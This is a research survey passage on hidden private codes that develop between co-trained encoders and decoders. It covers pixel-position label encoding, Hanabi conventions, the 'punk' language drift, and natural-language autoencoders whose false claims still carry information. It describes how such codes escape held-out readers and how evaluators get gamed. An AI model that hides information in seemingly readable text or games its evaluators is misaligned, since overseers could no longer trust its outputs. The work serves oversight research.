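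The usual test, which varies only the seed, was therefore a reasonable proxy in this case. Different seeds already produced the variety in conventions that affected the scores, and rewriting parts of the code added nothing measurable. This may be because Other-Play is designed to remove arbitrary choices, which leaves fewer for the settings to influence. Settings can matter more elsewhere. The study cites work by Forkel and colleagues in which two settings, including the bonus for varied actions, meaningfully affected the cross-play scores of agents trained with the same base algorithm.

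The result comes from one game, one base algorithm and one coordination method. One team also made all 22 implementations by varying the settings. Implementations by separate teams working from a written description might differ in ways that team didn't think to vary.

I would be especially cautious about applying it to natural-language autoencoders.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an initial stage of supervised training on Claude's summaries. Runs with different seeds normally share this stage and a base model. Either could produce a shared convention, and a new seed leaves both unchanged.

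### A digit hidden in one pixel

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives a detailed example of an independent decoder exposing a code. It studies methods for explaining classifiers that train two networks together. The first, a selector, takes a whole input, such as an image of a handwritten digit, and picks the few features (here, pixels) that matter. The second, a predictor, receives only those pixels, with the rest masked, and predicts the digit. People can then look at the selected pixels to see which parts of the image identified the digit.

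The two networks share the objective

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda R(s)\big],$$

where y is the correct label, s is the selection, m(x,s) is the masked picture and R(s) is a penalty that grows with the number of selected pixels. Some methods set a fixed limit instead of a penalty. In the terms used so far, the selector is the encoder, the predictor is the co-trained decoder and the masked picture is the message.

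The selector can classify the digit itself and encode the answer in the position of the pixel it selects. For example, it could select the top left pixel for a zero and the one beside it for a one. The pictures have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the choice of a single pixel can carry up to 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. A penalty meant to keep explanations simple favours this code. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under the penalised objective selects at most one feature.

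To detect such codes, they train a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on pictures in which a coin flip decides whether each pixel stays visible:

$$\max_\eta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\big[\log q_{\text{eval}}(y \mid m(x,r);\eta)\big].$$

The coin flips r have nothing to do with the digit, so EVAL-X can't learn to associate positions with labels and has to rely on what the visible pixels show. Jethani and colleagues compared three jointly trained methods (L2X, INVASE and BASE-X) with their own alternative, REAL-X, whose predictor learns from random selections in the same way as EVAL-X:

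| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X selected one pixel per picture. The decoder trained with it identified the digit from that pixel almost every time, while EVAL-X did little better than guessing.

An earlier test called ROAR would have missed this because it retrains a predictor on the masked inputs that the selector produces, instead of using a held-out predictor.

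Jethani and colleagues also checked the competence of EVAL-X. On synthetic data with 11 features, they trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible feature subsets and used these models as the standard. EVAL-X gave AUROC scores that were 0.001 to 0.027 lower (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and it ranked the methods in nearly the same order.

This check is inconclusive for the digits. Coin flips leave about 392 of the 784 pixels visible, so EVAL-X almost certainly never trained on a picture with only one visible pixel, and unfamiliarity may explain part of its failure with L2X. But one black background pixel gives very little information about the digit, so even an ideal reader that didn't know the code should do badly.

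The pattern was similar for chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The jointly trained methods reached at least 73% accuracy with their own predictors and between 51.7% and 54.0% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists then ranked the selections for 50 X-rays without a fixed order of presentation. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other methods' averages ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

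### Codes that EVAL-X misses

In one synthetic dataset, a single feature determines which of the others affect the label. L2X selected this feature only 24% of the time, but when it left the feature out, its choice of other features could still reveal the missing value to its own predictor. Yet its accuracy was 67.1% with that predictor and 68.4% with EVAL-X, so accuracy alone showed no swap gap.

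Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, explain how this can happen. By their definition, an explanation is "encoding" if the choice of features says something about the label that the values of those features do not:

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a,$$

where E_v records whether the selector chose the subset v, and a stands for the values in that subset.

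They illustrate the problem with three fair coins, a, b and c, each worth 0 or 1. The label copies a if c is 1 and b if c is 0, with a 10% chance of error. The selector shows whichever coin the label copies, but never shows c. The co-trained predictor can use the visible coin's position to determine which rule applies, so it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the label matching that coin. EVAL-X treats the visible coin as equally likely to be relevant or irrelevant, so it assigns a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

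Both readers then guess the same label and are right 90% of the time, so the swap gap in accuracy is zero. The average log-probability does differ, at about −0.33 for the co-trained predictor and −0.44 for EVAL-X. But EVAL-X still scores the encoding explanation higher than it would score an honest selector that always shows a (−0.61) or one that always shows c (−0.69).

Puli and colleagues prove that the highest possible EVAL-X score always belongs to an explanation that does not encode. In this example, that explanation would show c together with whichever coin c points to. The guarantee no longer helps if the selector may show only one coin, and researchers often impose such limits to keep explanations short.

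Puli and colleagues found the same problem with images. Each image had four patches, and the colour on the left determined whether the label came from the top-right or bottom-right animal. An encoding explanation that showed only the relevant animal scored −0.41 with EVAL-X, better than the −0.61 for a non-encoding explanation that always showed the bottom animal. When they limited REAL-X to one patch, it produced the encoding explanation for every image, even though its predictor had learned from random selections. An independent predictor was therefore not enough to prevent the code.

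Their alternative, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v; y \mid x_v = a)\big].$$

The penalty measures how much the choice of features reveals beyond their values. With α set to 20, the encoding explanation fell to −0.87 and the honest one stayed at −0.61. However, another model has to estimate the penalty, and multiplying the estimation errors by 20 can make an honest explanation score poorly.

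EVAL-X itself can also be wrong. Puli and colleagues mention an experiment on retinal photographs in which parts of an image scored higher than the whole. An ideal reader would never do worse, on average, with more information, so a result like this is a sign that the evaluator is inaccurate. Their definitions apply to selected features, and they leave free-text explanations to future work.

### Keeping one reader in reserve

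Once a held-out decoder's score enters the reward, training adapts the encoder to that decoder, so it is no longer held out. Freezing the decoder's weights does not prevent this, because the encoder can still learn odd phrases that make the frozen decoder give the right answer.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that an evaluator can easily lose its value as a test. They took a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 92.5% accuracy. After it made each prediction, they searched the review for words that would lead the evaluator, EVAL-X, to the same answer, and presented those words as the explanation. With direct access to EVAL-X, they needed only one word.

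They also did this without access to EVAL-X. They trained four stand-ins for it with different random seeds and selected words by majority vote. The real EVAL-X then reached 83.0% accuracy from 50 words and 91.0% from 100. Hsia and colleagues treat a drop of more than 10% as a sign of encoding, so both explanations passed. A reader that had no part in training can therefore still be an unfair test if a very similar reader was used in training.

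Some of these explanations are not private codes in the sense used here. Anyone can tell from the word "wonderful" that a review is probably positive. Hsia and colleagues object that the method chose the words to signal a label it had already predicted, so the words give no insight into how the classifier reached that label. Still, a word that one family of evaluators associates with praise may not suggest praise to a person.

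Dingeto encountered a related problem with a released autoencoder for one 7-billion-parameter model. Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims raised the training score, but a separate claim-by-claim audit showed no improvement. The verbalizer had mostly merged and rearranged sentences, which changed the units counted in the score.

Using the held-out score to choose a checkpoint is a milder form of contamination. Suppose ten checkpoints would each score 0.70 with a typical outsider, but their scores with any one outsider vary with a standard deviation of 0.03 because some wordings happen to suit that outsider. If the variation is roughly normal, the best of the ten will score about 0.746 on average. With a co-trained score of 0.90, the reported gap would be about 0.15, although the gap with a typical outsider is 0.20. Testing more messages would not correct this, because the variation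 comes from the choice of outsider.

Choosing one checkpoint out of ten conveys at most 3.3 bits about the reader, whereas a reward provides feedback throughout training. Selection is therefore unlikely to create an elaborate code, but it can favour a checkpoint that happens to suit one reader. Selection is also a poor way to avoid codes that training encourages. Jethani and colleagues note that researchers could use EVAL-X to choose among jointly trained selectors, but the best solution for those methods is a code, so this would work only if training had not reached that solution.

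A researcher therefore needs at least two outside decoders. One can help to compare checkpoints and settings during development. The other should stay in reserve until the encoder, checkpoint and scoring rule are fixed. The researcher can run the competence check on the reserve decoder before then, as long as the results don't influence the encoder. The reserve decoder should differ from the development decoder in more than its random seed, given how well the stand-ins for EVAL-X worked. If the researcher retrains the encoder because of a disappointing result with the reserve decoder, the next test needs a new one.

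## What have swap tests found in agents trained to communicate?

Agents that invent their own signals usually fail to communicate with partners they didn't train with, as expected from the relabelling argument. They do better when something outside the training pair, such as different penalties for different signals, makes one code better than the others. Agents that start from human language, or train with a listener that knows it, have a public code available from the start but can still stop using it. Most of the direct evidence comes from small networks trained between 2019 and 2023.

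### Twelve Hanabi agents

In Hanabi, players build five coloured stacks of cards, ranked one to five, for a maximum of 25 points. A player gives a hint by pointing out a partner's cards of one colour or one rank, so every hint has a public meaning set by the rules. A pair can also give a hint a private meaning. One agent that Hu and colleagues trained hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while a separately trained agent took the same hint to mean "play the second card".

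Hu and colleagues compared four training methods. The base method, SAD, trains agents by self-play. The second adds an auxiliary task to SAD, predicting whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown. The other two methods add Other-Play to each of these. For each method, they trained four network architectures with three seeds each, giving twelve agents for the pairwise matrix.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Cross-play without the worst agent |
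|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 | 3.02 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 8.61 | 18.28 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 6.44 | 21.09 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 1.99 | 22.49 |

The self-play scores differ by at most 0.16 points, so nobody could have used them to predict which agents would work well with partners they hadn't trained with. In the matrix for SAD, each agent does well with itself but fails with all eleven others, including those with the same architecture. With Other-Play added to SAD, the agents with the simplest architecture cooperate almost perfectly with one another. Scores drop as the networks become more complex and different strategies appear.

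Other-Play improves the scores by making some private codes useless during training. The five colours are interchangeable under the rules, so Hu and colleagues randomly relabelled them for each player separately in every training game. If an agent uses red to mean "discard your first card", its partner may see the hint as green, so the convention fails.

In a variant of the lever game, two players each score 1 point if they choose the same one of nine levers, or 0.9 if they both choose a tenth. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine. They score 1 with their own partner but average 0.11 with a stranger, whose choice matches theirs one time in nine. Other-Play agents choose the tenth lever because it is the only one they can still identify after the levers are relabelled, and they score 0.9 with anyone who reasons the same way.

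Other-Play protects only against conventions that are disrupted by the relabellings researchers include. The worst partner among the agents trained with SAD and Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't disrupt this convention because it doesn't depend on which colour the agent names.

Cross-play scores also vary a good deal between studies. The ten SAD agents of Yu and colleagues averaged 14.12 points with one another, compared with 2.52 for those of Hu and colleagues. Hu and colleagues also downloaded a published self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their seed, although they had selected it for its cross-play score. A cross-play average therefore describes a particular set of agents, and only loosely the method used to train them. Hu and colleagues give no score for players who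 ignore each other's hints, so the 2.52 can't be compared with a chance level.

### Cheap signals for common messages

Hints in Hanabi have a fixed literal meaning, but the symbols in an ordinary signalling game mean nothing in advance. Agents that haven't trained together can then coordinate only if the game itself favours one code. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020) made some messages more common than others and some signals take more energy, which agents could use to settle on the same code. The most efficient code uses the signal that takes the least energy for the most common message, the next lowest for the next most common, and so on. Morse code similarly gives the common letter E a single dot.

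In the paper's simplest game, the sender had five possible messages, called intents, and ten signals with different energy costs. The most common intent came up 44% of the time and the rarest 9%. The researchers trained five independent pairs with the energy cost and five without it. Both groups scored 0.97 in self-play. In cross-play, the pairs trained with the cost scored 0.58 and those trained without it scored 0.15, which is lower than the 0.44 a receiver would score by ignoring the signals and always guessing the most common intent.

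The 0.58 has a standard deviation of 0.22, and a later study suggests that the spread matters more than the average. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) trained ten pairs on a game of the same form. Ordinary self-play agents scored 0.88 with their partners and 0.42 with strangers, with a standard deviation of 0.29. When the researchers kept only the top 10% of training runs, both scores rose to 0.96. Some of the other runs had probably settled on an inefficient code, such as one that uses a signal that takes a lot of effort to send for a common intent. This does little harm when both partners have learned the same code, but it can ruin communication with a stranger who has learned the efficient one.

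They then made the game harder by adding redundant signals. One signal was cheapest, and the other sixteen came in four groups of four, with the same cost inside each group:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Self-play, best runs only | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Other-Play, told which signals are interchangeable | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| QED, which works this out for itself | 0.93 | 0.93 |

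The 0.57 is close to what a simple calculation predicts. An efficient pair uses the signal that takes the least effort for the most common intent, and assigns the four signals in the next group to the other four intents in an arbitrary order. Agents from different pairs then always agree on the most common intent, which contributes 0.44, and agree on each of the others one time in four, which adds 0.56 × 0.25 = 0.14, for a total of 0.58. These agents share part of a code and have private words for the rest, which the average alone would not show.

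QED compares the codes of independently trained pairs to find signals that a pair can swap for one another without loss, then applies Other-Play to them. Its agents treat each group of four such signals as a single signal, so they must use more expensive groups. The resulting code scores 0.03 lower in self-play than the best private codes.

Bullard and colleagues also removed the two sources of common ground, signal costs and unequal intent frequencies, in turn. They scored agents by the probability that the receiver gave to the correct intent. When all five intents were equally common, QED agents scored 0.20 in cross-play, the same as guessing, whether or not the signals had costs. With unequal frequencies but free signals, they scored 0.27. A receiver that ignored the signal and matched its guesses to the frequencies would average 0.28, so the free signals conveyed essentially nothing to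 partners the sender hadn't trained with. The score reached 0.93 only when signals had costs and frequencies were unequal.

### A public signal that the reader misses

The 2020 study also had a more realistic version in which simulated bodies communicated by moving their joints. Each movement was a long series of positions and rotations, and the energy it took was the feature on which strangers could coordinate. None of the agents could immediately understand strangers in the task with ten intents. Bullard and colleagues therefore trained an outside observer on the movements of some agents and tested it on others that it had never seen. The observer received either the whole movement or only the amount of energy used:

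| Number of intents | Always guessing the commonest | Observer sees the whole movement | Observer sees only the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

These figures are for agents that trained on whole movements, without a preliminary stage that taught them to save energy. The paper's introduction attributes the 0.61 to runs with that stage, but its results table lists it for runs without the stage.

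The observer scored higher when it had less information. A whole movement contains everything needed to calculate the energy, but it also contains the individual agent's habits, and the observer probably learned those instead. So an outsider's low score doesn't prove that a message has no public content. Although the observer had practised on agents from the same population, with five or ten intents it did no better than always guessing the most common one until the researchers told it which information to use.

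### Consistent within a team, unreadable outside it

In the games so far, communication was all or nearly all of the task. In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, Lo, Foerster and colleagues (2023) studied teams that also had to move around a grid. In Predator-Prey, four agents try to surround two moving animals. In Find-Goal, three agents have up to 512 steps to find a location. Each message is four numbers.

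Their method, CACL, trains agents to send similar messages at about the same moment in a game and different messages in different games. They compared it with three others. AEComm agents send a compressed version of what they see, PL agents get a bonus for reacting to messages, and DIAL agents learn from error signals that pass back through the messages. Lo and colleagues then mixed agents from separate training runs. In Predator-Prey a higher reward is better, and in Find-Goal fewer steps are better:

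| Method | Predator-Prey, same method | Predator-Prey, other methods | Find-Goal, same method | Find-Goal, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACL | −17.20 | −28.78 to −24.61 | 469 | 472 to 488 |
| AEComm | −37.86 | −31.56 to −28.49 | 480 | 440 to 473 |
| PL | −27.07 | −31.56 to −22.89 | 492 | 440 to 488 |
| DIAL | −22.85 | −29.73 to −22.89 | 476 | 473 to 488 |

All of these results are poor. A Predator-Prey team that never attempted a capture would lose 2 points in the longest possible game, or 8 if the step penalty counts once per agent. The mixed teams lost far more, so they must have made many failed attempts. In Find-Goal, every combination used at least 86% of the available steps. Lo and colleagues report the corresponding self-play results as learning curves, which show that performance fell but don't give an exact swap gap.

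Lo and colleagues conclude that CACL is the most robust method across seeds, and that agents cope especially badly with partners from other methods. The Predator-Prey figures support the claim about CACL. Find-Goal gives it weaker support, since CACL's lead over DIAL is about 7 steps and each average has a standard deviation of more than 15. The claim about partners from other methods doesn't hold generally. In both tasks, AEComm agents did better with partners from every other method than with other AEComm agents, much like the VDN agents in Hanabi.

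Other measurements from the same study show that the CACL messages were consistent and informative. When different members of one team received the same observations in Find-Goal, their messages had an average cosine similarity of 0.92. A small network trained on the messages could tell which of five regions contained the goal 91% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Agents from other runs still needed 469 steps on average. This looks like a learnable code that is private to a whole team, although the agents from other runs may also have failed because they moved in incompatible ways.

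### English as a stepping stone

Researchers can avoid the problem of arbitrary symbols by starting with agents that already know a human language. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) tested whether such agents keep using it. The first agent translated French into English, and the second translated that English into German. Each had first learned its task on its own, from ordinary translations. The researchers then trained them together on photograph captions, rewarding the first agent according to the probability the second gave the correct German sentence. The second agent learned from the same sentences, so both could adapt, and the reward did not require the sentence passed between them to be English.

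They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. Higher is better, and the joint results are averages over three runs:

| Training | English in the middle | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent trained further | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
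| Both trained, with a reward for likely English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both trained, with rewards for likely English and for matching the photograph | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Without a constraint, the English score fell by more than half while the German score rose by about 8 points. Most of that improvement did not depend on drift, since training only the second agent, with the English unchanged, gave 6 of the 8 points. Letting the first agent change its English added another 2, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 between runs.

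Some of the changes to the agents' English were simply clumsy, such as repeating words and dropping small ones like "to". Other changes were clearly part of a code. In one pair, the first agent began to write "punk" where the human caption had "child", doing so in 15 of 35 cases, and the second agent could translate it as "Kind", the German for child. The training data never associated the two words, so the pair must have acquired this meaning during joint training.

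The extra rewards show which parts of the code each kind of anchor can affect. The reward for likely English, based on the probability that a separate language model gave to the sentence, made the text more fluent but didn't ensure that it kept the original's meaning. When the original described an old man in a black jacket, the agent trained with this reward mentioned a man in a jacket but left out the colour. On a separate set of texts, the agent's English included 21% of the adjectives in the human translation with this reward, compared with 32% without it.

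Adding a reward for matching the photograph brought the share of adjectives back to 33%, and Lee and colleagues found no cases like "punk" in those runs. The language model assigned these sentences slightly lower probability than those from runs with only the fluency reward, but they were closer to the human English. The final German also improved, so in this task the constraints didn't force the agents to choose between readable English and good results. The constraints may even have kept training from settling on poor codes.

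Lee and colleagues measured the drift by comparing the English with human translations, without swapping in another German translator. A drop in BLEU can come from a private word, missing information or a good paraphrase. An independent translator would help to tell these causes apart. It would fail to mention a child when the message said "punk", but it would cope with a paraphrase, and no translator could recover a colour that the message left out. For a fair comparison, it would need training on human-written photograph captions, since the original second agent improved a great deal just by training on captions.

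### Nonsense that one listener understands

Wang, White and colleagues (2021) swapped in held-out listeners in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*. In their game, a speaker describes one of three pictures of coloured shapes so that a listener can pick it out. They first trained listeners on correct captions such as "red square". Then they froze one listener and rewarded a new speaker whenever that listener gave a high probability to the right picture. They kept other listeners, trained on separate data, out of the speaker's training to use as held-out decoders.

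The speaker had no previous training in English, so the anchor was in the listener. Wang and colleagues compared speakers that could use only the 15 tokens found in the captions with speakers that could use all 51,000 or so tokens of GPT-2, an early language model. With new pictures, and averaged over ten seeds, the results were:

| Speaker's vocabulary | Training listener | Held-out listener | Tokens that also occur in captions |
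|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| About 51,000 tokens | 94% | 36% | 1% |

Guessing would give 33%. The speaker with the large vocabulary had a code that worked on pictures it had never seen, but only with the listener it had trained with, so an ordinary test on new data would not have revealed the problem. Almost none of the speaker's tokens came from the language of the captions.

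This happened even though the listener never changed. In the translation chain, the second agent could learn that "punk" meant child, but here the speaker had to find strings that already happened to draw a useful response from the listener. The listener had learned only a handful of words, and its response to the other 51,000 or so was essentially arbitrary. Wang and colleagues measured listeners' uncertainty about different kinds of message and found that a single listener was very confident about strings unlike anything in its training. A speaker can exploit that confidence, but another listener that is just as confident about the same string may pick a different picture.

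They tested this explanation by training speakers with up to 30 listeners at once and averaging the listeners' answers. If a nonsense string makes one of 30 listeners certain of the right picture but leaves the other 29 guessing, the average probability of the right picture is (1 + 29/3)/30, or about 0.36, barely above the one-in-three chance level. A correct caption works with all 30, and each listener was at least 92% accurate on captions. As the number of listeners grew, the gap between training and held-out listeners closed. Simulating a group by randomly switching off parts of one listener didn't work, presumably because the variants share most of its quirks.

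With 30 listeners, 48% of the speaker's tokens came from the captions' vocabulary, up from 1%, and new listeners could now identify the pictures. Since roughly half the tokens were still outside that vocabulary, a small swap gap between listeners of one kind doesn't guarantee that the messages look like the language those listeners trained on.

### When is a low score informative?

The last column puts the gaps from different games on one scale where the chance level is known. It gives the share of the above-chance score that agents lose when a partner they did not train with replaces their training partner. If the share is above 100%, the new partner would have done better by ignoring the messages.

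| Experiment | Training partner | Stranger | Chance | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullard and colleagues, 2020, free signals | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 155% |
| Bullard and colleagues, 2020, costly signals | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 74% |
| Bullard and colleagues, 2021, redundant signals, QED | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, 15 tokens | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 18% |
| Wang and colleagues, about 51,000 tokens | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 96% |

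The largest loss in the table is the least surprising. When signals use no energy and have no built-in meaning, agents have no public code to learn, so those trained separately were bound to fail together. A high cross-play score in a game like this needs explaining, and the usual reason is that the game contained some common ground, such as the energy each signal requires.

The loss of 96% is more informative because a public code was available. The listeners could read captions, so a speaker that used captions would have done well with all of them, but the speaker learned a different code in training. The loss of 18% with the small vocabulary is harder to interpret. These speakers could use only words that the listeners knew. They may have used some of those words in slightly unusual ways, or the training listener may have had an advantage on borderline messages. Giving both listeners human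 captions would help distinguish these explanations.

Hanabi's hints are only partly anchored. They have public meanings, but a player also needs to know how the partner expects them to respond to a hint, which the rules don't specify. The SAD agents understood the literal meaning of every hint and still scored 2.52.

The difference between the groups also helps explain why adding partners works in one case and fails in the other. Hu and colleagues trained populations of agents in Hanabi and did not get high cross-play scores, while Wang and colleagues got a clear improvement from a population of listeners. Those listeners agreed about captions but not about nonsense, so a speaker could satisfy all of them only by saying something close to a caption. Without an anchor like this, a population can agree on any convention, and a second population can agree on a different one.

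### Speakers built from language models

More recent speakers usually begin as pretrained language models, so they are tied to natural language much more strongly than the small networks were, but they also have far more ways to depart from it. Some researchers try to limit this drift by freezing the listener. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), a speaker writes summaries and earns a reward when a frozen question-answering model can use them. The paper argues that freezing reduces drift because the listener cannot adapt to the speaker's innovations.

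That should prevent codes like "punk", which need a listener that learns. But a speaker can still exploit a frozen listener's blind spots, as the results of Wang and colleagues show. A listener trained on a wide range of English probably has fewer blind spots than one trained only on shapes and colours, and testing with a held-out listener is the natural way to find out how many of them a speaker could exploit.

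In *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026), reinforcement learning through a listener raised the score by 6.5 points on spatial questions that require several views of a scene, while fine-tuning the speaker on its own successful messages raised it by only 2.2 to 2.3. Both figures come from a listener that reasons step by step before it answers, which appears to be the same underlying model as the listener that scores answers directly. Changing how the listener reasons helps check whether the gain depends on one way of answering, but it is a weaker test than changing the model. Fine-tuning uses messages that the untrained speaker already produced, which are likely to be ordinary English, whereas reinforcement learning can take the speaker further from its starting point. The larger gain could therefore reflect clearer descriptions, or descriptions that suit this listener in particular.

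Speaker and listener can also begin as the same model. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trains Molmo, a model that handles images and text, to describe objects so that a listener can find them. In two of its comparison settings, the listener is a pretrained Molmo of the same size. Speaker and listener would both start with any odd associations Molmo learned before this training, so testing the speaker with another copy of Molmo would give only weak evidence of whether outsiders can understand it.

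*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) replaces one model's reasoning with text written by another, then records whether the receiving model reaches the correct answer and whether several models reach the same answer. The layout is that of a cross-play matrix, but the writing models were not rewarded for a listener's success. The researchers also point out a problem that affects swap tests generally. If the text states the answer, any reader can copy it, so a high score doesn't show whether the rest of the reasoning is intelligible.

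The loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues, which found no swap gap, comes closer to testing a trained language-model speaker. But the outsider was the base model the speaker was trained from, so the result doesn't show that an unrelated reader would do equally well.

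## What have the tests found in text that describes a model's activations?

The clearest examples of private codes in natural-language autoencoders come from small models that read artificial stories. Released autoencoders for larger models show much weaker signs of codes, but researchers have mostly tested them differently, by rewriting the descriptions while keeping the same decoder.

### Stories with known facts

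Nobody knows exactly what an activation from ordinary text contains, which makes it hard to tell whether a description of it is true. Dingeto avoided this problem in a July 2026 preprint by generating stories from a template. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, each drawn at random from a list of 8 to 20 words. Dingeto trained a small language model on 120,000 of these stories and took its activation at a fixed sentence in the middle. The model processes text from left to right, so the activation can contain the name, place and object, which come before that sentence, but not the activity and ending, which come after it.

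Dingeto first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor with supervision on correct descriptions of whole stories. He then alternated between fitting the reconstructor to the verbalizer's descriptions and training the verbalizer on its own samples that gave the best reconstructions. Three runs used these stories, and two more used stories about a marketplace, with different word lists and a less rigid template.

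To find out which claims are grounded, Dingeto replaces ("flips") one stated word at a time with another from the same list and measures how far the score falls:

$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}).$$

Here z is the description, z with the subscript ¬c is the same description with claim c flipped, and r̃ is the chance-corrected reconstruction score. A claim counts as grounded if the drop is larger than a threshold, such as 0.05. Dingeto also checks each claim against the story, which gives four combinations:

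| | The reconstruction depends on the claim | The reconstruction doesn't depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| True | A useful description | A correct statement that adds nothing, perhaps a lucky guess |
| False | A possible private code | An invention that the reconstructor ignores |

### A compass described as a mirror

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. Later she juggles and finds a bead. The verbalizer's description puts her at a market with a mirror, after which she paints and finds a shell. The reconstructor still rebuilds the activation with a score of 0.94. Flipping each claim in turn gives:

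| Slot | Story | Description | Drop in score after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The name is the only true claim in the description, and it hardly affects the score. Replacing the false word "mirror" with another object lowers the score by 0.11. Since the score compares the reconstruction with the activation from the real story, "mirror" must have helped the reconstructor get closer to that activation, even though it would give a human reader the wrong object.

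Flipping "paint" does the most damage, even though the activation was taken before the story mentions an activity. The word can't describe the activity, so the pair must be using that slot to send something else. In the marketplace stories, too, one code occupied a slot for content the target model had not yet read.

The flips show that these words carry information, but not what that information is. "Mirror" could stand for the compass, or for something that has no slot in the description, such as one of the random filler sentences in the story. The five lists leave plenty of room for this, allowing 20 × 12 × 12 × 8 × 8 = 184,320 different descriptions, or about 17.5 bits. Six of those bits are in the activity and ending slots, where the verbalizer can't determine the right answer, so using the words for another purpose carries no penalty.

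All five runs developed codes. In the affected slots, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 0.30 to 0.80. The descriptions also could have been more truthful. In the marketplace runs, a linear probe (a simple decoder fitted to the activation) recovered some facts 55 to 72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15 to 26% of the time.

### The same descriptions with another reconstructor

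A false claim can be grounded without being a private code, because some false words might help any reconstructor by resembling the right ones or tending to occur with them. That is unlikely here, because after the swap to an independent reconstructor, the share of grounded claims in the slots with codes fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded.

The swap gap of 0.17 to 0.38 in the overall score shows that the co-trained reconstructor gets more from the text than an independent one does, and the flips show which words the extra information comes from. The independent reconstructor trained on other phrasings gave much the same result.

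In the runs where Dingeto trained the target model to keep the name, place and object easy to decode, a new verbalizer correctly described Mia in the forest with a compass. Flipping any of these three facts worsened the score by 0.32 or 0.33. The verbalizer also correctly stated that she juggled, but only by luck, and flipping that fact did not worsen the score. None of the five runs of this kind had codes, although the activity and ending slots could still have carried them.

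Making even one fact easy to read prevented the codes altogether. Dingeto had expected that making only some of the facts easy to read would push the codes into the remaining slots. The experiment used a single seed and one type of story, and Dingeto doesn't identify the mechanism.

### A similar pattern in Pythia-160M

Dingeto also trained autoencoders on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. The descriptions named common words that were supposed to occur in the last 64 tokens, so that their claims could be checked. The verbalizer named 406 words in 400 descriptions, and only 6% of those words occurred in the last 64 tokens. Yet the reconstruction depended on 48% of the words, so at least 42% were absent from those tokens but still useful to the reconstructor.

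These figures come from the most lenient threshold, a drop of 0.02. At a threshold of 0.05, the share of grounded words falls to 29%, and the minimum share that is both false and grounded falls to about 23%. At 0.10, the two shares fall to 15% and about 9%.

Dingeto measured grounding on Pythia only with the co-trained reconstructor, so no swap has confirmed that these words are a private code. They show the same signature as the codes in the stories, but in real text they could have a more ordinary explanation. A description that names "river" is false if the passage only mentions a lake, but it would still help almost any reader guess what the passage is about. In the stories, random draws remove most such connections.

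Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence that such connections matter in a much larger model. They deleted individual claims from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. Removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim related to the text hurt it more than removing an unrelated false claim. Both patterns were noisy, and too weak to show which individual claims were true. For Pythia, an independent reconstructor could help show whether the connection is public, since "river" should then help that reconstructor too.

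Making the content of Pythia's activations easier to read had a smaller effect than it did in the stories. The share of true words rose to 44%, but the share of grounded words also rose, to 78%, so the gap between them narrowed only from 0.42 to 0.33.

### Rewriting the message

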